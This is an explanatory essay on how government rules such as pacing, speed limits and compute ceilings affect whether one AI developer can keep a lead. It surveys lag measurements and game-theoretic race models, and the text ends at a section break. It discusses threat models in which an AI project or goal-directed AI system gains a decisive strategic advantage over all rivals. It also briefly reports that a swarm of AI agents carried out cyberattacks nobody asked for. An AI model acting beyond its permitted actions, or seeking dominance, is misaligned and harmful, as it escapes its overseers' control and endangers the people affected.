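# How Government Regulation of AI Development Affects Whether One Developer Can Hold a Lead

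## What a lead in AI is and how large leads are today

A few organisations train the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field in the United States, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai follow some months behind. Governments have begun to restrict sales of advanced chips and require safety tests, and they are debating rules on how fast and how far development may go. These rules rarely affect all developers equally, so they can widen or narrow the gap between the leading developer and the rest. How much that matters depends on how large the gap is and whether anyone could turn it into lasting dominance.

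A *frontier developer* is a company or state project that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The *leader* is the developer with the most capable model, and any developer behind it is a *follower*. Training and running models takes *compute*, or computing power, which engineers often count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Some developers keep their models closed and sell access to them. Others release *open-weight* models, publishing the trained parameters for anyone to run or modify. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed.

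A lead in AI can be measured in two ways. The *time lag* is how many months after the leader a follower reaches the same capability. The *capability gap* is how much more capable the leader's model is than the follower's on the same day. When progress speeds up, a constant time lag becomes a larger capability gap because the leader improves more in each month of the lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a snapshot from June 2026, using an index of benchmark results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, a level that a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model in June scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was about three months behind by time lag and nine points behind by capability gap.

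### When a lead could become decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard argument about whether one AI project could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. He defined superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work. His argument compares the time lag between the leader and the nearest follower with the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the transition is shorter than the lag, the leader finishes before the follower has started, and for a while only one project has superintelligence. If the transition is much longer than the lag, several projects go through it at the same time and none is ever far ahead of the others.

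Bostrom sorted transitions into fast (minutes to days), moderate (months to years) and slow (decades or more). Based on earlier races, he took a few months to a few years as the typical lag between the leader and the next project. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States put a satellite into orbit four months after Sputnik. With lags of that length, a fast transition would almost certainly leave one project alone in front, a slow one probably would not, and a moderate one could go either way. The main reason to expect a short transition is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

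Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could dominate even in a gradual transition, which some readers had ruled out. He accepted their premise that AI will transform the world much as the industrial revolution did, only 10 to 100 times faster. But he pointed out that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have beaten the entire world of thirty years before, as with the Germany of 1939 against the world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years. Technology projects have held leads of that length, and Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that some AI project would gain the ability to dominate.

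He presented this as an analogy, but it has a weakness. The Germany of 1939 had thirty years' worth of better aircraft, steelworks and trained soldiers as well as better ideas, while a developer that is four months ahead has only a better model. To gain a comparable advantage, the developer would need a model that can design and build things very quickly, or one that can win without such resources, for instance through cyberattacks or persuasion.

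Another objection is that rivals can copy the leader. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could outgrow everyone else, because ideas leak. They do leak in AI today, as engineers change jobs, companies publish papers, and followers train their models on the outputs of more capable ones, which researchers call distillation. But the lags that analysts measure already include the effects of copying, so leakage limits a lead without eliminating it. How much it limits a future lead depends on whether copying speeds up when research does. If ideas spread through hiring and reading, they spread at a human pace, so the lag in months stays the same while faster research widens the capability gap. A follower that trains on the outputs of the leader's newest model could keep up better, as long as the leader keeps selling access.

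Hanson also stressed specialisation, noting that no town or firm went through the industrial revolution alone because each bought most of what it used from others. In 2019, K. Eric Drexler similarly described AI as a large collection of specialised services from many suppliers. On this view, the best developer of coding models would still depend on other companies' chips, robots and laboratories. The usual reply is that AI research differs from other specialities because skill at it can produce the others. That reply works for abilities that come from better algorithms, but less well for factories or for data that only a rival holds.

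Finally, states have armies and courts. Bostrom himself expected a government to try to take control of a project close to superintelligence if it noticed in time. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states would sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and that the threat of sabotage might deter it. This is a strong objection to the idea that a company could rule the world, but a weaker one to the idea that a state could, because a government that takes over the leading project also takes over its lead.

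A leader that is able to dominate others may also choose not to. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. Bostrom thought human leaders hold back partly because they are unsure of winning and cannot count on all their subordinates to go along. He thought an AI system with its own goals might have neither problem.

### How fast the frontier moves

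All of these arguments depend on how much capability a month of lead represents. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. It then runs a model on the same tasks many times and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

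In March 2025 the best horizon was about one hour, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 METR estimated that they were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

If a follower is *L* months behind the leader on the same trend, and horizons double every *d* months, the leader's horizon is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's. The last column below shows the effect of a hypothetical, much faster doubling.

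| Time lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times | about 4,100 times |

A follower one year behind could handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's under the older trend, and about a tenth as long under the present one. This illustrates Kokotajlo's point that a lead can grow in substance even if it stays the same length in months. The table covers tasks with checkable answers at 50 percent reliability, and nobody knows how a tenfold difference in task length converts into money or military strength, so it should not be read as a measure of power.

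### How far apart the developers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability score, and gives each benchmark a difficulty (the capability at which a model would score 50 percent) and a slope (how sharply scores rise around that point). Epoch chooses the values that best predict all the benchmark results together. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, so a lead in points can be converted into months.

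The gaps between the top US developers are small. In Epoch's data from late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. At 14 points a year, the gap between first and last is under four months, and the margins of error overlap. The companies may be improving at different rates. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) fitted a trend line to each developer and got 25 points a year for Anthropic and 14 for OpenAI. But Anthropic's figure drops to 18 if one model, Claude Mythos Preview, is excluded, so the difference is based on very little data.

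Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. StanislavKrym (2026) reposted the passage on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei was explaining why a six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run was a real sacrifice, so he had some reason to make leads sound short. Epoch's data support at least his estimate for the US companies.

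Estimates of the US lead over China vary more. For each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model and counted back to the last day when the best US model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It reached fourteen months because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model has to rewrite software in another programming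 language, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, which is hard to do with tests they have never seen.

CAISI's way of adding up the results also shows how a small difference in scores can hide a large one in ability. Its model gives each AI system *i* a capability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and sets the probability of success at

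*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

CAISI then rescales capability so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point gap that makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task about fourteen times higher. On an easy test, both models solve close to 100 percent of the tasks, so their percentage scores barely differ despite this gap.

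That is a reason for caution with the percentages in the press. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a 2.7 percent gap between the two countries' top models, based on Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports around 3 percent. Converting either figure into months requires knowing how hard the underlying tests are. CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and its estimate of eight months is close to Epoch's average.

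Later Chinese models came closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the model, released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of about six months. In cyber skills, the lag was about four months.

On July 16, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. It beat the best American models on a test of front-end coding, the part of web programming that users see, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had nearly erased the US lead. scaling01 found that the size of the gap depended on the measure. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to everyday coding and agent tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below a US model released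 seven months earlier.

Kimi K3 was even further behind in cyberattack tests run jointly by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American centre, CAISI. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best US models. The testers also gave the models 41 known browser flaws to exploit. The best US models gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. So Hanson's point about specialisation, that a follower can lead in one area and be far behind in another, has some support. But Kimi K3 was behind in the areas that matter more for strategic advantage.

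scaling01 makes a further distinction that these figures tend to blur. A backward-looking lag tells how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. A forward-looking lag tells how long the follower will need to reach what the leader has now, and it is the one that matters for Bostrom's argument, because it is the period in which the leader has a capability to itself. It is also a forecast, and therefore less certain. From the trend lines scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its launch, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen. That is about twice the backward-looking lag for the same pair of countries.

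The gap between closed and open-weight models is about the same as the gap between the United States and China, because both comparisons involve largely the same models. Epoch estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four months on average from January to May 2026, up from three months in its previous study. Its method favors the follower, because it counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is better with 95 percent confidence. Other reasonable measures of the same data give longer lags. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher gives six months, and the average capability gap of 8 points equals nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

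The lag is often longer in particular fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports that open models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test in September 2026 and six to seven months behind in cyber skills in October. The lag has its most direct practical use in cyber skills. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards. UK AISI estimates the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

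All these figures describe models that outsiders can test, but the leading companies also have unreleased ones. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and gave it only to selected partners. Epoch left it out of the index for lack of public results, but scaling01's estimate of 161 points would have put it above everything on Epoch's list. Epoch warns that its figures may understate the true gap because leading companies hold back their best models for safety, business or competitive reasons. Followers have unreleased models too, so adding six weeks to every lag would be wrong. But a company that uses its best model for its own research and sells a weaker one has a larger lead than any public tracker can show, and its rivals cannot be sure how large that lead is.

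If lags of a few months to a year are taken at face value, Bostrom's argument alone does not determine whether a lead of that size would be decisive. It would be if the transition to superintelligence took a few months, but probably not if it took ten years. These lags also overlap with the lower part of Kokotajlo's range of four months to three years, so on his argument a gradual transition would not settle the question either.

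### From a pause to pacing

The idea of using rules to slow the whole field became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands signed it, but no major developer stopped. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability is developed within a jurisdiction, which need not mean halting work. Amodei, who had opposed a pause, called for pacing that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down made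 little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He still rejected a full stop, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He argued that coordinated pacing could allow another year or two for safety work without the United States losing its lead.

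## How rules change a race in theory

Two rules can slow AI development by the same amount and still affect a lead differently. The effect depends largely on whether the rule starts on a set date or at a set level of capability. In a simplified example, two developers each double their capability every 3.6 months, which is METR's recent figure for time horizons, and the follower is six months behind. The leader is then 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, times as capable as the follower.

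### Four rules applied to the same race

Suppose a government halves the speed of both developers from a set date, so that each one's capability doubles every 7.2 months. The leader is 3.2 times as capable as the follower on that date and stays so, because both keep growing at the same rate. But the 1.67 doublings the follower needs to reach the leader's current level now take 12 months instead of six, so the forward-looking lag doubles at once. The backward-looking lag, which trackers like Epoch's measure, rises to 12 months gradually over the first year, so the public figures would understate the change during that year.

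Now suppose the government halves developers' speed only above a set capability threshold. The leader reaches the threshold first and slows down, while the follower continues at full speed until it gets there six months later. From then on, the follower repeats the leader's path, still six months behind. But six months now contain fewer doublings, so the gap shrinks to 2^(6/7.2), or about 1.8 times.

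If regulation sets a hard ceiling, the leader has to stop there, and a follower six months behind catches up six months later. If the government later lifts the ceiling, they start again from the same point.

Finally, suppose only the leader waits six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay. Six weeks is about 1.4 months, so the lag falls to 4.6 months and the gap to 2.4 times.

Whether a rule slows developers from a set date or only above a capability line affects Bostrom's comparison of the lag with the length of the transition to superintelligence. Suppose the lag is six months and the transition would also take six months at full speed. A rule that halves both developers' speeds from a set date stretches the lag and the transition to 12 months each, so the leader still finishes just as the follower starts. If the rule instead halves speeds only above a capability line at the start of the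 transition, the transition takes 12 months but the lag stays at six, so the follower starts when the leader is halfway through.

All this assumes that capability is a single number that grows at a steady rate, though AI-driven AI research could change that rate. It also assumes that the rules bind both developers fully, that nobody stores up chips or ideas during a slowdown, and that the follower learns nothing from the leader.

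The last assumption is the least realistic, and dropping it changes the answers. Suppose the follower gets half its speed from its own research and half from copying, and copies faster the further behind it is. Write *G* for the gap in doublings, *v* for the leader's speed, *u* for the speed of the follower's own research and *k* for the ease of copying. The gap then changes at the rate

d*G*/d*t* = *v* − *u* − *kG*

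and settles at *G* = (*v* − *u*)/*k*. If a rule halves *v* and *u* but leaves copying as easy as before, *G* settles at half its old value, whether the rule started on a date or at a line. A leader that waits six weeks gets its lead back over the following year or two, because a follower that has come closer has less to copy. For the same reason, a follower takes longer to reach a ceiling.

| Rule | Follower learns nothing from the leader | Follower gets half its speed from copying |
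|---|---|---|
| Both speeds halved from a set date | 12 months, 3.2 times | 6 months, 1.8 times |
| Both speeds halved above a set capability | 6 months, 1.8 times | 6 months, 1.8 times |
| Hard ceiling | gap closes after 6 months | gap closes after about 8 months |
| Leader alone waits six weeks | 4.6 months, 2.4 times | back to 6 months, 3.2 times |

The right-hand column gives the values at which each race settles, which hold only while copying stays easy. If the leader responded to a slowdown by keeping its best models in-house, and this made copying half as easy, both kinds of halving would end with a lag of 12 months and a gap of 3.2 times.

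### Skipping safety to stay ahead

Developers choose their speed, partly by choosing how much safety work to do, whereas the calculation treats speed as given. Economists and game theorists have modeled that choice, but they have little data to test their models on because there has been only one AI race and it is still going. The models are useful mainly for working out which assumptions lead to which results.

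*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0, when the team does not care who wins, to 1, when it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

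When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. If the leader chose more safety than that, the runner-up would do better by taking enough risk to overtake it. When the leader chooses safety *s*, a runner-up that is Δ behind can win by choosing safety just below *s* − Δ, and winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore better for the runner-up if *s* − Δ is larger than *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* being larger than Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If enmity is half as strong, the same lead reduces the risk to 40 percent.

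More teams usually make things worse, because the top two are then likely to be closer together. Better information usually makes things worse too. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for *e* = 1 and µ = 2, where the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as skipping every precaution:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
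|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, must weigh a small gain in its chance of winning against a certain increase in danger, but a team that knows a rival is right behind it knows it will lose the race if it is cautious. More teams and more information do not always raise the risk, however. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. If capability matters little and enmity between teams is low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

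This model has no regulator, but a crude one is easy to add. If a law forces every team to take full precautions, every score falls by the same amount, the most capable team still wins, and the risk disappears. If the law binds only the leader, the leader loses. With two teams, full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the follower now overtakes by setting its safety just under 0.7, so the risk of disaster is about 30 percent, compared with 70 percent without any law. The outcome is safer even though the leader loses, because the follower no longer has to compete with a leader that is also cutting precautions. With more teams, the followers would also race each other, which could remove much of that benefit.

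The model also implies that a leader takes more risk when its lead is smaller, so a rule that narrows the gap but leaves safety to the developers would make the race more dangerous.

These results depend on each team choosing once, without being able to react to the others, and on a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster harms every team equally. A company might benefit from a rival's limited accident, and it would then have less reason to want others to be careful.

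### When penalties help and when they do harm

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when a regulator should punish developers for unsafe speed. In their model, developers race over many rounds. A safe developer pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*. Each round brings some income, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability *p*, and in each round a regulator may catch it and take away that round's income. They studied which strategy spreads when developers copy whichever has paid best so far.

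When the prize is close and dwarfs the income along the way, two thresholds decide the matter. Two safe developers split the prize. Two unsafe ones also split it, but they get it *s* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. As a group, developers therefore do better with safety if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

For safety to spread by imitation, the risk has to be higher. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize when it meets a safe one and half when it meets another unsafe one, which adds up to three halves. A safe developer gets only one half, from meetings with other safe ones. So safety spreads only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

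*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety on their own, so penalties are unnecessary. Below 33 percent, everyone gains from speed, and an effective penalty only destroys value. Penalties help between the two thresholds, where every developer would be better off if all were safe, yet all end up unsafe.

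Adding teams raises the upper threshold until developers no longer choose safety on their own at any level of risk. In a large field, at least one developer is almost always unsafe, and it wins. Han and colleagues also modeled retaliation by including developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. This strategy sustains cooperation in many repeated games, but it made no difference here because a developer that has already lost the big prize has little left to threaten its rival with.

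When the prize is far away, income from each round matters more, and developers lose more by being caught taking risks than they gain from speed. They then tend to act safely, sometimes more safely than is good for them. If the risk of a setback is low, heavier monitoring can reduce the total benefit, and Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should then encourage risk-taking.

That advice follows from counting only the developers' earnings as benefits. The main results also hold if a setback hits all the developers, but the calculation still leaves out people outside the race. If unsafe AI could seriously harm those people, penalties would be justified at lower levels of risk than the formulas imply.

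A follow-up by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, models a race in which safe developers can punish unsafe ones themselves, for instance by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to share research. Punishment slows both the target and the punisher. If it is severe enough to stop an unsafe rival altogether, safe development prevails throughout the middle range, although neither side makes progress while the punishment lasts. Safe developers can instead reward each other with help to go faster. In several of the cases studied, such rewards kept development both safe and quick, without the risk of over-regulation.

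In these models, all developers start level and can get ahead only by skipping safety, so a penalty that removes the advantage of skipping safety also removes the lead. A developer that leads because it has better researchers or more chips would keep its lead under the same penalty.

Laboratory games offer some evidence on how people behave in such races. In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), players choose each round between a safe option that adds 1 point of progress and an unsafe one that adds 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and every unsafe choice raises the chance that the player loses all their winnings at the end. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies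 behave the same way, a rule that leaves a follower far behind may keep the leader careful, as Armstrong and colleagues would predict, but make the follower more reckless. However, volunteers in a short game have much less to lose than a company does, and they don't have to persuade a board or engineers.

### When a follower gives up

A follower can also quit, and then even a small lead becomes permanent. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, worked out when this happens. In their first model, two firms compete for the same patent, and one started slightly earlier. Each firm's chance of a discovery grows with the time it has spent on research. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one research programme, but if neither firm quits, both expect to lose money.

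The follower then drops out immediately, however small the head start. The proof works backwards from what would happen if both firms kept going. The leader would be the first to reach the point where it expects to break even. From then on it would never quit, and the follower, still expecting a loss, would have to. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything. It would have had a real chance of making the discovery first by luck, but that is not enough because it could never become the more likely winner.

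Followers stay in the race if they can leapfrog the leader. This can happen when research comes in stages, because a firm with less experience can get lucky, complete the first stage early and become the favourite. It can also happen when firms see each other's progress only after a delay. In a model of this second case, each firm can advance zero, one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. A firm knows where its rival stood at the end of the last period but not what the rival is doing now. When the firms are level and close to the finish, both take two steps. A follower one step behind sometimes takes two steps and sometimes quits, so the leader has to take two steps some of the time as well. A follower two steps behind quits, and the leader slows to one step per period.

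The shorter the delay in observing a rival's progress, the smaller the gap from which a follower can recover. With no delay, a follower gives up unless it is exactly level. On this argument, a law that made developers disclose their research progress would favour the leader, which could then respond in time whenever a follower sped up. A ceiling has the opposite effect, because it guarantees that a follower will catch up if it keeps going. A slowdown from a set date doesn't change the order or improve the follower's chances. A larger prize keeps followers in the race longer.

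AI companies do not currently behave much like this. Several have stayed in the race for years while trailing by months, and they earn money from models that are not the best. The result of Fudenberg and colleagues depends on the winner taking everything and on the gains being too small for two competitors. A government that finances a follower for security reasons does not care whether the follower breaks even. The result would become more relevant if each new generation of models cost so much that only one developer could earn the money back.

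According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, most models of AI races assume that the winner takes all. This assumption makes results easier to derive, but it also gives developers a stronger incentive to win than they would have in a market with room for several.

### When everyone shares the disaster

Developers may slow down voluntarily if they are afraid enough of a disaster that would ruin them all, but models from the past year differ on whether they would. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race between two equal players in which no catastrophe is large enough to stop them. If a rival is going to deploy its system anyway, the shared loss is the same whoever moves first, so only the advantage of being first affects the decision.

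*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gets a more hopeful result by letting each firm see when the other stops. In its model, two firms develop at the same speed, stopping is permanent, and the danger grows as the more advanced firm goes further. With perfect visibility, both stop no later than the point where, if its rival had stopped, a firm's percentage gain in profit from one more step would be smaller than the added chance of disaster. A firm can safely stop first at that point because it knows the other will see this and have no reason to continue. Both firms still go at least as far as a monopolist would.

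If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can also become stable. Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. When firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped and loses little by waiting. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

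In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same economists let firms speed up, slow down and resume, and they allow one firm to start ahead. Safety research advances at a constant rate *g*, as a fraction of the fastest possible development speed. Disaster becomes possible once the leader's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and it becomes more likely (or at least no less likely) as the excess grows. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh condense the danger of racing into one number, the effective hazard, and find three cases:

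| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | racing only |
| Between the two values | racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | pacing, with constant racing ruled out |

The two values differ because when both firms speed up, each gains α from its own progress but loses β to its rival's, whereas a firm that speeds up against a rival already racing gains the full α, since it loses β either way. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the values are 0.5 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, where the hazard is 0.9, a leader that tries slowing down until its racing rival catches up earns only about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, but that loss is enough to rule out the attempt.

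In the middle case, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Once both are pacing, neither gains by breaking away, as long as each would notice if the other did. A government rule that got both to slow down at the same time might therefore need little enforcement afterwards.

In the pacing equilibrium, however, the leader gives up its lead. Once it is far enough ahead of safety research, it stops or slows down while the follower develops at full speed until it catches up, and then the two advance together. The leader accepts this only if safety research is not too far behind. Otherwise, waiting would take too long, and the leader prefers to keep racing and hold its advantage.

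Pacing is also harder if firms can hide their progress. Suppose a rival sees a new model only after a delay *L* from when it is built. A firm that stops pacing can then gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before anyone notices. If *g* = ½ and the delay is six weeks, as it was between the internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement, that lead equals three weeks of development at full speed. In the middle case, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest making hidden progress visible through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the access of an employee.

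Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that information about rivals raises the risk, because in their model each team chooses its level of safety only once. Learning that a rival is close can then only lead a team to take more risk. A developer that can respond later can restrain itself on the condition that its rival does too, but only if it can see what the rival is doing. The case for compulsory transparency is therefore much stronger if developers can slow down again after they have started to race.

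### A common speed limit

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a race with a rule that sets one speed for everyone. Three equal labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The comparison covers the period from AI that automates the work of machine learning engineers to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any lab wipes out all three. A lab that moves faster reaches the end of the period with less safety knowledge but has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year head start over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

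Gan asks how much a month of delay would have to lower the total hazard before a lab accepted it. Under a common rule, all labs arrive together and their chances of winning do not change. The only cost of waiting is that profits come later, so a reduction of *r* = 0.25 percent is enough. A racing lab demands

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, κ the advantage of arriving early and π the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs this comes to 8.3 percent, 33 times as much. Most of it is the second term, the fear of losing the prize. The first term is larger than *r* because each lab counts only its own third of the danger it creates.

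| Situation in Gan's model | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

A lab that restrains itself alone achieves much less. If it cuts its research to the level of the unlimited common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Gan's formulas also show that the lab would arrive about four years after its rivals, and that its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in eighty.

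Rules that require safety work without limiting speed also fall short in this model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which five leading AI developers and the chip maker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, is a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that does not limit speed. To see what such an agreement might achieve, Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent. The labs respond by using all the rest to make their models more capable. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to 54 percent, but the same amount of safety work under a common speed rule would lower it to 4 percent.

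Complete openness would work just as well as a common rule. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead or gain by hurrying. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so they keep some of their lead. Openness would also help foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

These numbers should not be taken as forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose the value of κ that makes labs race at the assumed speed, so the strength of the competition is an input. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a racing lab's demand is only about seven times that of the common rule. The finding that one lab's restraint achieves less than a common rule depends less on such choices, because it follows from rivals being free to carry on. Gan's labs all start level, and Fudenberg and Koh's model has a leader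 but no regulator, so neither model shows whether a common rule would preserve or erase a head start.

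## Ceilings on computing power and capability

A ceiling erases a lead only if it covers everything that makes a model more capable, so that the leader has to stop at the limit while the followers catch up. Actual proposals limit one quantity, such as training compute or a score on a test, and developers can go on improving whatever the rule leaves out. The developer that does this best may keep or gain a lead.

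### Limits on training compute

A compute ceiling forbids training runs that use more than a set number of operations (FLOP). For today's language models, engineers estimate the operations a run needs as six times the model's parameters times the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. An inspector can check this figure against the hardware, because 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed need about a month to do that many operations. A developer therefore knows whether a run is legal before starting it, and a regulator can look for violations by tracking large data centres. Existing laws with compute thresholds mostly use them to trigger duties such as testing.

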